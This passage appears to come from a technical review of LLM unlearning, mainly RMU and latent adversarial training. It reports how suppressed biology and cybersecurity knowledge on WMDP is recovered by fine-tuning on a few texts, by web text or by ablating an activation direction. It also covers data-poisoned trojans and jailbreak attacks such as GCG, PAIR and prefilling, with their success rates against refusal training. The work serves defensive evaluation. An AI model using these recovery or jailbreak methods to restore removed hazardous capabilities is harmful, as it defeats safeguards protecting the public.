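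For RMU, Doshi and Stickland found that quite general text is enough. They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, for 1,000 steps, and report that 100 were enough in most cases. WMDP accuracy (in %) changed as follows:

| Model and subject | Original | After RMU | After OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
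| Llama-3-8B, biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

The scores after RMU are below chance (25%) because this test required the model to write an answer, and the RMU models often failed to give one. Some of the rise after the attack therefore comes from the models choosing an option again. But even measured from 25%, the attack recovered about 95% or more of the drop in score in every row.

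A customer could therefore undo RMU by accident while using a fine-tuning service to train a model on ordinary text, so checking customers' data for hazardous material would not be enough to prevent this.

Evidence conflicts on how general the text can be. *Beyond Forgetting*, which tested RMU and related methods, found that a small number of forget-set texts or harmless texts from the same field fully restored the knowledge, but Wikitext did not. One likely reason is that Wikitext is RMU's usual retain set, so further training on it has little to correct. OpenWebText is broader, and Doshi and Stickland found that RMU raised perplexity on it from 7.9 to 8.5 in Zephyr-7B and from 13.6 to 16.5 in Llama-3-8B. Training that repairs this damage could also weaken the scrambling. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the amount of training may matter too.

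### How much of the recovery is fresh learning?

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so a model that had lost its knowledge could appear to have kept it.

The objection is strongest where the attacker trains on the forget set, since the biology part overlaps with the question writers' sources. The 50 forget-set documents that Ataee and Triantafillou used for relearning may therefore have taught the model some answers. They also point to a case where gradient ascent had badly damaged Zephyr-7B, and fine-tuning raised its WMDP score by partly repairing the model as a whole, without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. General repair is a less likely explanation for the RMU results of Łucki and colleagues, since MMLU had fallen by only one point.

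The clearest response to Feng and colleagues comes from attacks that involve no training. Neither removing a direction from a model's activations nor pruning the model can teach it virology. Yet removing a direction restored biology accuracy completely, and it recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy even without using the original model.

The knowledge recovered by fine-tuning on ten texts is hard to attribute to new learning. The attackers cut each text at 1,024 tokens, so the model saw at most about 10,000 tokens of harmless biology, yet it then answered roughly 400 more questions correctly. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that training on texts from one WMDP subject, biology or cybersecurity, restored knowledge in the other, even though cybersecurity texts do not contain the answers to biology questions.

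Doshi and Stickland did not test whether OpenWebText teaches the answers to a model that never knew them, but the scores are evidence against it. All four ended within about a point of the original model's, as one would expect if training uncovered old knowledge. If the model were learning the answers for the first time, there would be no reason for the scores to stop there.

Hu and colleagues ran such a control on three other datasets. They took models that had never learned the target facts and trained them on the same background texts, and the models did no better than before. They did not run the control for WMDP. It would be difficult there because models learn that material in their original training, and there is no otherwise identical model without it.

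The held-out test rules out fresh learning if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked that independence with the invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V, a little above chance. Part of that excess probably comes from reporting the best of several runs.

Another possible leak for biology is that training on T in multiple-choice format could teach a model to use shallow clues in WMDP-Bio's answer options on V. Such clues might yield about 49% on the full test, close to the 49.8% that RMU reached after the attack in 2026. The deduplicated questions may contain fewer clues, but the biology result is still weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the result for dates, where the options reveal much less about the answer.

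## How is the latent adversary added?

Removing a single direction from the activations undid most of RMU's suppression, and RMU's training includes no test for this kind of change. Latent adversarial training adds one. Before each weight update, an adversary (a search procedure, not a second model) looks for a small change to the activations that would bring the hazardous knowledge back. The update then trains the model with that change in place. The method grew out of adversarial training, which became standard in work on image classifiers.

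### Adversarial training on inputs

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may get it wrong after an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training searches for such changes and trains the classifier on the altered images. With x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change and θ for the weights, the objective is:

minimise over θ: the sum over examples of [ maximum over δ of loss(model(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

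In the inner problem, shown in the brackets, the adversary finds the change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, training adjusts the model's weights to keep the loss low despite that change. The perturbation bound, ε, limits the size of the change. Without it, the adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the training would then reward a wrong answer.

No formula gives the worst δ for a neural network, so developers approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

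1. Start from a shift of zero or a small random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the shift, which shows the direction in which the loss changes fastest.
3. Move the shift a little way in the direction that helps the adversary.
4. If the shift is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Suppose ε is 1 and a gradient step produces the shift (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The projection halves it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction.

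The outer step then treats this shift as a constant, although the worst shift depends on the weights and will change slightly after the update. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst shift is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem applies when the adversary maximises the same loss that the model minimises, which is not the case in RMU-LAT.

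A language model's input tokens are discrete, so gradients can't adjust text in small steps as they can adjust the pixels of an image. Several groups therefore shifted the token embeddings. Latent adversarial training shifts the activations at a deeper layer.

### Untargeted latent adversarial training

The name "latent adversarial training" comes from work on image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* reports that classifiers trained to resist altered inputs were still highly susceptible to small changes in their hidden-layer activations, and introduces further training against those changes.

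Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to language models of up to seven billion weights. They split the model at one layer. The part up to that layer, f, turns the text into activations, and the rest, g, turns the activations into predictions. The objective becomes:

minimise over θ: the sum over examples of [ maximum over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

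Only the position of δ has changed. Since f produces one vector per token, δ is also a set of vectors, one for each token the adversary may shift. This version is untargeted, meaning the adversary pushes the model away from the desired output y but not toward any particular alternative.

Casper and colleagues wanted protection against inputs that nobody had thought of during development, not against an attacker who edits activations. One of their test cases was the trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone plants by poisoning the training data and that a particular trigger sets off. A search over possible prompts is very unlikely to find the exact trigger. But the trigger has to act through the activations, so a search over activations may set off the same behaviour without finding the prompt.

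The latent search includes activations that no possible input would produce. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage because it may make up for failures that developers never find, but it can also train the model on states that will never occur. To limit this, they clipped the shifted activations to the range of values found in the current batch of text. Even a perfect adversary covers only inputs whose activations lie within ε of those of some training text, so the training does not test jailbreaks that move activations further.

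Their experiment on text generation came closest to unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, planted eight trojans, and then trained it on desirable examples only, with an adversary at layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they also trained with shifted embeddings, and with random shifts that matched the adversary's in layer and length.

On the BeaverTails dataset, LAT made the model forget undesirable text with less harm to its performance on desirable text than shifted embeddings did. On Anthropic's human preference dataset, all the methods had nearly the same trade-off, probably because the preferred and rejected replies are so similar. LAT was better at removing trojans on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, although Casper and colleagues had planted the same eight trojans in both cases. Under some settings, every kind of training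 they tried, including LAT, left the trojans more firmly in place than before. LAT's consistent gains over ordinary adversarial training in their image experiments therefore only partly carried over to language models.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues suggested, as future work, training a model never to output a given set of harmful texts, even while an adversary shifts its activations to make it produce those texts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues did this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Casper and Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers.

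Targeted LAT gives the adversary a specific unwanted output, written ỹ:

adversary: minimise over δ: loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

model: minimise over θ: loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In refusal training, x is a harmful request, ỹ is a reply that complies and y is a refusal. The adversary shifts the activations until ỹ becomes likely, and the model is trained to produce y anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary shift only the activations of the request, because the adversary is optimized on ỹ and the model on y.

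An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce incoherent text, and learning to resist this may not stop the model from complying with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training on refusals in Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training reduced general ability less and was about as good, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It was much worse against GCG prompt search and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

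For unlearning, the unwanted output is the forget-set text. To find the shift that makes the model predict that text best, the adversary minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. For a single token, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

Sheshadri and colleagues added this adversary to several unlearning methods. The simplest case is their version of gradient ascent, where the model's loss on each forget-set token is −log(1 − p) and the adversary's is −log p, with p the probability the model assigns to that token. Raising p therefore lowers the adversary's loss and raises the model's. When p is 0.9, the adversary's loss is 0.11 and the model's is 2.30, and these values swap when p is 0.1.

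### The RMU-LAT algorithm

In RMU-LAT the two sides no longer measure the same thing. The adversary still works on next-token prediction, but the model trains on RMU's loss, the distance between its activations at layer ℓ and the random target c·u. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of text from the forget set.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Use PGD to find the shift δ, no longer than ε, that most reduces the error in predicting that text.
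3. Keep δ in place and compute the forget loss, the average squared distance between the shifted activations and c·u.
4. Take a batch from the retain set and compute the retain loss with no shift.
5. Update the weights to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.
6. Discard δ and begin again with new text.

As Sheshadri and colleagues write it, the loss in step 5 is:

total loss = average of ‖h(t) + δ − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

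The formula is the same as RMU's except for δ, and its symbols have the same meanings. Sheshadri and colleagues also kept the settings Li and colleagues had used for Zephyr-7B and trained the same MLPs, those in layer ℓ and the two layers before it.

The retain loss has no adversary because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour on ordinary text the same, and the model will process that text without a shift in its activations. As a result, nothing in the loss protects general ability when the activations are shifted.

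The adversary adds computation to training. Plain RMU never has to run the layers after ℓ, but the adversary's loss depends on the model's final predictions, so every round of PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the whole model. The total computation is still modest for a model of this size. Each training run took less than 12 hours, and RMU-LAT needed only one high-end processor.

### What follows from having two different losses

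Danskin's theorem does not apply here because the shift that best restores the forget-set text may not be the one that moves the activations furthest from c·u. Reducing the loss at the text-restoring shift is therefore not guaranteed to reduce the worst-case distance.

Having the adversary maximise the distance instead would restore the guarantee, but with the shift at layer ℓ it would achieve almost nothing. If an activation lies at distance d from the target, the worst shift of length ε points directly away from the target and makes the loss (d + ε)². The model reduces that loss by moving the activation towards the target, just as in plain RMU, so the adversary would only make the gradient larger.

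The mismatch between the two objectives therefore serves a purpose. Next-token prediction gives the adversary information about which directions in the activations carry usable knowledge, which distance to a random vector does not provide. However, the mismatch also makes a falling training loss weaker evidence of robustness than it would be in ordinary adversarial training, since the fall shows only that the model withstands the shifts this adversary found.

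### A shift at the RMU layer

The description of RMU-LAT is inconsistent about where the shift goes. The formula above, from the paper's appendix, adds δ to the activation at layer ℓ, the layer that RMU steers. In the main text, Sheshadri and colleagues report that they tried various combinations of layers and got the best results by shifting the activations immediately before the RMU layer, and they repeat this elsewhere in the appendix. The overview of their released code mentions a notebook for unlearning on WMDP but does not specify the layer.

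The shift is more likely added at the earlier layer. Two passages of prose support this, and the one formula that suggests otherwise may be loose notation for "with the shift present". The placement matters because the two options train different things.

The formula can first be taken literally, using activations with two entries. Suppose a forget-set token's activation is (2, 0), the target is (0, 6) and the adversary has found the shift (1, 0). Without the shift, the loss is 2² + 6² = 40. The shift moves the activation to (3, 0) and raises the loss to 3² + 6² = 45. If the shift stayed fixed, training would bring the loss to zero by moving the unshifted activation to (−1, 6), because adding (1, 0) then gives the target.

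| Activation before the shift | Loss without the shift | Loss with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), where training starts | 40 | 45 |
| (0, 6), the optimum for plain RMU | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 6), the optimum for this fixed shift | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore learns to place its activation away from the target, so that the adversary's shift moves it there. This does not make the model less sensitive to shifts. If the adversary picks (−1, 0) instead, the activation lands on (−2, 6) and the loss is 4, which is higher than if the model had placed the activation on the target.

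The adversary does pick again at every step, so what counts is the average over its choices. For one activation h, with m for the average shift:

average of ‖h + δ − c·u‖² = ‖h + m − c·u‖² + average of ‖δ − m‖²

The last term doesn't contain h, so changing the weights can't reduce it while the shifts stay fixed. The optimum is h = c·u − m, which is the plain RMU target if the shifts average to zero (m = 0) and is otherwise at most ε away from it.

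The model could also learn to anticipate a different shift for each text. This would hinder forgetting, because the activations would then vary with the text and carry some information about its content.

All this happens because no trainable weights lie between the shift and the point where RMU measures the distance, so none can learn to offset the shift before that point.

### A shift one layer earlier

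When the shift is placed before layer ℓ, the activation passes through that layer before RMU measures it. Suppose the activation entering layer ℓ is (2, 0). The layer then has to add (−2, 6) to reach the target (0, 6).

If the layer adds that same correction every time, any shift in its input remains in its output. The shifted activation (3, 0) becomes (1, 6), and the loss is 1. To hit the target, the layer has to cancel each shift, adding (−3, 6) when the shift is (1, 0) and (−1, 6) when the shift is (−1, 0). A layer that does this no longer passes on the first entry of its input, so every activation along that line becomes (0, 6).

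The same thing holds in general. Write F for layer ℓ, v for the activation that enters it and J for the derivative of F at v, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. For small shifts, the output is roughly F(v) + Jδ. If the shifts average out to zero, the forget loss is then approximately:

‖F(v) − c·u‖² + average of ‖Jδ‖²

The first term is plain RMU. The second is the adversary's contribution, which training can reduce this time by making the layer less responsive in the directions the adversary uses. Over many steps, the layer learns to send each hazardous activation and those near it to the target, whereas plain RMU sends only the activation itself.

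Those directions are also the useful ones to block, because the adversary is optimized to find directions that restore the forget-set text. This is the strongest reason to expect RMU-LAT to be harder to undo than RMU. Many successful attacks on RMU find a change, in the prompt or in the activations, that gets a usable signal past the trained layers, and a layer that cancels small changes leaves fewer such changes to find.

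The size of this reduction depends on the bound ε and on the weights of the MLP in layer ℓ. RMU-LAT trains three layers, but two of them come before the shift, so only this MLP can learn to cancel it directly. RMU-LAT does not train the layer against shifts larger than ε.

The model can also appear robust in training without being robust. When the shift is added before layer ℓ, the adversary's gradient has to pass back through that layer. The vanishing gradient that Dang and colleagues counted as a defence against prompt search would then give the adversary poor guidance, and PGD could miss a shift within the bound that undoes the unlearning.

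An adversary placed at layer ℓ avoids that part of the problem because its gradient passes only through the later layers, which RMU doesn't change. Placing it before layer ℓ gives the model something worth learning but exposes the adversary to RMU's noise. A possible remedy is to reward the adversary for bringing activations closer to the original model's, which worked for Łucki and colleagues against the same noise in prompt search.

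Sheshadri and colleagues found that moving the shift back another layer, to ℓ−2, required a smaller bound, because otherwise the adversary kept the model from unlearning successfully. They don't explain why, and the earlier position ought to help, since it puts two trainable MLPs after the shift. One likely reason is that activations usually have smaller norms in earlier layers, so the same bound ε is a larger fraction of the vector. A shift that enters earlier can also grow as it passes through the extra layer.

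### Why expect the knowledge to go, and not just hide better?

Sheshadri and colleagues start from evidence that fine-tuning changes models only superficially. They cite Jain and colleagues, who compare fine-tuning to modifying a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. The model behaves well on the kinds of input it was trained on, but the capability reappears when something bypasses the wrapper.

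Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT is better at removing the neural circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They reason that models represent features more abstractly in their activations than in their input, so changing the activations can trigger a capability without the wording that would normally trigger it. If training keeps penalising the capability however the adversary triggers it, hiding the capability would no longer work, and the weights that produce it would have to change.

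They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to later work. The question was still open about seven months later, when *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) listed the mechanisms behind robust capability removal among its topics for future research.

The argument also fits gradient ascent better than RMU. With gradient ascent, the loss depends on the model's final output, so training can change the weights after the shift, including those that turn the activations into facts about viruses. With RMU, the loss is computed at layer ℓ. Training changes three MLPs and leaves every later layer unchanged, with or without an adversary.

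RMU-LAT could therefore remove facts stored in those three MLPs, and Li and colleagues did assume that MLPs store knowledge. The second step of the argument fails for facts stored in later layers, because pressure on layer 7 cannot change what layer 20 contains. RMU-LAT can only strengthen the barrier in front of those facts. A strong enough barrier is as good as removal against a user who can only send prompts. But an attacker who can change the weights, which the adversary in RMU-LAT never does, may be able to get around it.

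### Difficulties in tuning

Both groups report that LAT is hard to configure. Casper and colleagues found that it was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more work to produce strong results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the choices of dataset, layers and perturbation size mattered.

RMU-LAT requires three choices of layer: where the adversary acts, which layers to train, and where to measure the distance to the random vector. Sheshadri and colleagues varied only where the adversary acts and kept Li and colleagues' settings for the other two, to keep the search manageable. In most of their other experiments, the adversary acted on four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate bound for each, but for RMU the layer just before the target layer worked best. A developer with a different model would have to search again, and Dang and colleagues' results suggest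 that the right layer is hard to predict even for RMU alone.

The bound, ε, is even harder to choose in a principled way. If it is too small, RMU-LAT is just RMU. If it is too large, the adversary can overwrite the activation completely, and its success has little to do with what the model knows about the text. Sheshadri and colleagues picked their bounds by trying a range of values. Casper and colleagues point out that the size of a shift is hard to interpret. A shift of length 1 may be trivial along one direction of the activations and enormous along another, whereas a change of one pixel value means the same anywhere in an image.

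One way around this is to rescale the activations before applying the bound, so that all directions vary equally. The adversary can then make large changes where activations naturally vary a lot and only small ones elsewhere. Casper and colleagues tried a simpler version that rescales each neuron separately, and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the full version on a model that was unlearning the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less, but with less of a trade-off in general ability. They also switched to LoRA in that experiment, so the rescaling may not have caused either effect. They still think this kind of bound could suit unlearning especially well.

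Training can also become unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it was key to alternate the adversarial batches with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text and to handle the invalid values that numerical errors produce. When they added LAT to R2D2, a method that already trains against GCG prompts, training was unstable, and they left the combination for later.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters and only one kind of adversary, PGD on the residual stream. Their released models include a Zephyr-7B trained with RMU-LAT on both biology and cybersecurity, so other researchers can attack the model without repeating the tuning.

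## What gains did the authors of the combination measure?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU-LAT in one experiment, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They released the results as a preprint in July 2024 and published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The figures below are from the preprint.

### Forgetting before any attack

The experiment compared RMU with RMU-LAT, and gradient ascent with and without the same kind of adversary. It used the forget and retain sets of Li and colleagues. Each method had three training runs with different random seeds, and each test used 1,000 questions. The table gives mean accuracy in %, with the standard error over the three runs. "Relearned" is the accuracy after a brief fine-tuning attack.

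| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | Biology | Cyber | Biology, relearned | Cyber, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 30.2 ± 0.5 | 37.4 ± 4.8 | 30.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 56.6 ± 0.5 | 32.1 ± 6.0 | 26.9 ± 3.0 | 29.6 ± 3.6 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 59.2 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 31.9 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
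| RMU-LAT | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 33.7 ± 0.6 | 25.0 ± 0.8 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

Plain RMU left biology scores about seven points above chance and cybersecurity scores about three. RMU-LAT brought both down to chance. The cybersecurity difference, 4.0 points, is about 3.5 times its standard error, so with three runs of each method it is probably real. The biology difference is larger, at 6.9 points, but RMU's biology scores varied more between runs, so it is only about 2.4 times its standard error. That is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs.

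Adding the adversary probably lowers the scores because the test questions don't look like the training texts. RMU trains on papers and code, and a four-option question produces somewhat different activations. If training with the adversary makes the model scramble all activations near each forget-set activation, it will affect more of the questions. That would suppress the knowledge more completely, but it wouldn't imply that any facts had been removed from the weights.

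### The price in general ability

RMU alone lowered the model's score by 0.7 points on MMLU and 3.7 on AGIEval. Adding the adversary lowered the scores by a further 1.2 and 2.1 points, for total losses of 1.9 and 5.8. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the side effects as minimal, which fits MMLU better than AGIEval, where the model lost about 15% of its original score. The further losses are 2.7 and 3.3 times their standard errors, so the evidence that the adversary lowers scores further is about as strong as the evidence that it improves forgetting.

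Sheshadri and colleagues give no scores by subject, so the averages may not reveal larger losses in subjects close to the forget set, like the fall in virology under plain RMU. With all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a further fall of 1.2 points in the average could come from a loss of about one point in every subject, or of about 23 points in each of three subjects and none in the rest.

It is also unclear how much of the extra forgetting required adversarial training. A developer can get more forgetting from plain RMU by tuning it more aggressively. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU also produced more forgetting than plain RMU on Zephyr-7B, but it lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points. RMU-LAT produced somewhat more forgetting than Adaptive RMU with somewhat less damage, but the two results come from different experiments with different baselines.

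Sheshadri and colleagues don't report two controls that would have helped explain the gains. One is plain RMU with settings strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The other is RMU with random shifts of the same size as the adversary's, which Casper and colleagues had used as a comparison in their earlier work on LAT. Without these controls, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adversarially chosen shifts from that of noise or stronger unlearning.

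### Relearning from two texts

The attack on the unlearned models was very simple:

1. Draw two texts at random from the forget set for the subject.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on those same two texts for 20 steps.
3. Measure WMDP accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 steps, and report the highest of the three.

The attack raised RMU's biology accuracy by 18.4 points, or about 184 of the 1,000 questions, and RMU-LAT's by 18.0 points. Two documents cannot contain the answers to that many questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Before the attack, RMU-LAT scored exactly 25% on biology, which is chance, so even this small experiment shows that a chance score does not prove the knowledge was removed.

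Sheshadri and colleagues state their main result as a recovered share. On average, they report, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and the original model for methods without LAT, and 59.9% for methods with it. Each figure averages four cases, two unlearning methods on two subjects. The separate shares follow from the accuracies above:

| Method and subject | Points lost to unlearning | Points regained | Recovered share |
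|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 30.6 | 18.4 | 60% |
| RMU-LAT, biology | 37.5 | 18.0 | 48% |
| RMU, cyber | 14.8 | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT, cyber | 18.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Gradient ascent, biology | 25.1 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 35.6 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Gradient ascent, cyber | 13.1 | 12.1 | 92% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, cyber | 13.6 | 10.4 | 76% |

The average share falls from 52% to 42% for RMU alone and from 97% to 78% for gradient ascent. The headline figures therefore make RMU look easier to undo than it was in this test and overstate how much LAT improved it.

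The RMU rows have a more serious problem. The attack restored 6.6 points to both RMU and RMU-LAT on cybersecurity, and almost the same number to each on biology. RMU-LAT recovered a smaller share because it had lost more points to begin with, so the number of points regained doesn't suggest that it was harder to attack.

Using the share is still reasonable if an attack undoes a fixed fraction of the suppression, because it should then regain more points from a model that has lost more. At RMU's rates, RMU-LAT would have regained 22.5 points on biology and 8.4 on cybersecurity. It regained 4.5 and 1.8 points fewer, respectively, which could be a small protective effect. But both shortfalls are smaller than the standard errors of RMU-LAT's relearned accuracies (7.4 and 2.0 points), so they could easily be noise.

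After the attack, RMU-LAT had lower accuracy than RMU on both subjects. On biology it scored 43.0%, against 50.3% for RMU, but the 7.3-point difference has a standard error of about 9.4 points, so the evidence is too noisy to show whether the difference is real. On cybersecurity the difference was 4.0 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. That difference is probably real, because RMU-LAT was already clearly lower by the same 4.0 points before the attack.

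The results are very noisy. A standard error of 7.4 points over three runs means that single runs typically differed from their mean by about 13 points. One possible cause is which two texts were drawn, since some pairs may reverse the unlearning much better than others. Each attack takes only 20 training steps, so repeating it with dozens of pairs, and using the same pairs on RMU and RMU-LAT, would have given a clearer answer with little compute. The variation also matters for anyone who attacks the one RMU-LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, because that model comes from a single training run.

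### How strong was the attack?

The two-text attack was weak compared with other attacks on plain RMU. It recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on cybersecurity and 60% on biology, whereas Łucki and colleagues had recovered over 90% on both subjects by fine-tuning on five or ten texts. The two-text results therefore give little indication of how RMU-LAT would fare against an attack that recovers nearly all the accuracy lost under plain RMU.

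Sheshadri and colleagues also write that LAT substantially decreases the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning that an attacker would need more data. Measuring that would require varying the number of texts and recording how many it takes to reach a given accuracy, but they used two texts throughout. They also report only the best of the three checkpoints, so their results don't show whether RMU-LAT slowed the recovery.

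They call it "surprisingly easy" for the models to relearn the unwanted knowledge, with or without LAT, and see much room for improvement against fine-tuning on a few examples. They report that two samples consistently closed more than half of the gap on average. This is true of the averages, but in three of the eight cases, all of them RMU or RMU-LAT, the attack closed less than half.

### The pair with gradient ascent

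LAT made a more visible difference to gradient ascent. Gradient ascent alone lowered the model's MMLU score by 11.9 points and left its biology score at 37.4%, while adding LAT reduced the MMLU loss to 3.3 points and the biology score to 26.9%. It is unusual for a defence to improve both unlearning and general ability, since robustness normally comes with some loss of ability.

Some of this recovery on MMLU may come from extra training on harmless text rather than from the adversary. To stabilise training, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in batches from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They mention these batches when explaining how they added the adversary, but they don't make clear whether they also used them with plain gradient ascent.

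The gains were also uneven. Sheshadri and colleagues write that LAT improved gradient ascent by a large margin under all evaluations, but cybersecurity accuracy barely changed, from 30.1% without LAT to 29.6% with it. After relearning, accuracy was 42.2% without LAT and 40.0% with it.

After relearning, models trained with gradient ascent and LAT regained 76–80% of their lost accuracy, more than models trained with either version of RMU. One would expect gradient ascent to remove more than RMU, since it can change weights all the way to the output. But the comparison isn't clean, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained gradient ascent through LoRA matrices of rank 64 and RMU through the full MLP weights, and changes made through LoRA may be easier to undo.

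### Harry Potter and prompts that extract knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues attacked their WMDP models only by fine-tuning. They tested prompt attacks on a different unlearning task, in which Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget the Harry Potter books. They started from Who's Harry Potter, a method that fine-tunes a model on a version of the books with names and magical details replaced by generic ones. They added a loss that penalises the model for predicting the original text, then trained this stronger baseline with and without an adversary that shifted activations to make the model produce that text again.

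The measure is called familiarity. The model continues a passage related to the books, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3 for knowledge that was not already in the prompt. A grade of 3 counts as one point, a grade of 2 as a fifth of a point and anything lower as nothing. Dividing the total by the number of passages gives these scores (in %, with standard errors):

| Kind of prompt | Original | Unlearned, no LAT | Unlearned with LAT |
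|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 2.7 ± 0.4 |
| Translated into Spanish | 68.3 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Jailbreak | 46.3 | 6.6 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 0.3 |
| With a summary of the books | 57.5 | 11.6 ± 1.4 | 3.9 ± 0.3 |
| With the opening lines of the first book | 70.5 | 3.2 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 0.2 |

The familiarity results are better evidence of resistance than the relearning test on WMDP. Adding a summary raised familiarity by 7.4 points without LAT and by 1.2 with it, so LAT reduced the attack's gain as well as the starting familiarity. The jailbreak had a smaller effect, raising familiarity by 2.4 points without LAT and 0.7 with it. The standard errors are small compared with these differences.

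But the choice of baseline makes the improvement on summaries look larger. The original Who's Harry Potter method, without the extra loss, scored 7.1% for familiarity when given a summary, so the stronger baseline, which adds that loss, did worse on this test. LAT also lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%. When Sheshadri and colleagues switched to LoRA and rescaled the activations before bounding the shift, most of the benefit disappeared. With a summary, familiarity was 13.0% without LAT and 11.9% with it.

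These results make it plausible that RMU-LAT would also resist prompts better than RMU does, but two differences weaken the inference. The Harry Potter training penalises the model's predicted words, so it can change any layer that affects them, whereas RMU-LAT changes only three MLPs early in the network. The prompts were also mild, since none came from a gradient-guided search like the enhanced GCG that worked against RMU.

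### Refusals under jailbreak

The paper's best-known gains are in refusals rather than unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B to refuse, then added one adversary that shifted the embeddings and others that shifted the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

They tried six attacks: plain harmful requests, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided search), PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt), and many-shot jailbreaking (which fills the prompt with examples of compliance) combined with GCG. GPT-4o graded the replies under the StrongReject scheme. The table gives success rates in % and the unweighted mean of all six attacks.

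| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Mean of six | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 17.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-2, refusal training | 12.2 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-2, R2D2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 44.1 |
| Llama-2, embedding adversary | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-2, embedding adversary and LAT | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 45.4 |
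| Llama-3, original | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3, refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3, embedding adversary and LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 61.3 |

LAT did at least as well as R2D2, which trains against GCG prompts, on every attack except AutoPrompt, which succeeded 0.6% of the time against LAT and never against R2D2. LAT needed about 700 times fewer passes through the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that it used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. This reduction in compute may matter more to a developer deciding how to protect refusals than the small differences in success rates.

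Most of the improvement over ordinary refusal training came from the embedding adversary, which cut the mean attack success rate on Llama-2 from 11.2% to 1.7%. LAT cut it further to 1.1%. LAT's additional gain is clearest against GCG, and its gains against PAIR and prefilling are within the noise of three runs. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train Llama-3 with the embedding adversary alone, so LAT's contribution can't be isolated in the Llama-3 results.

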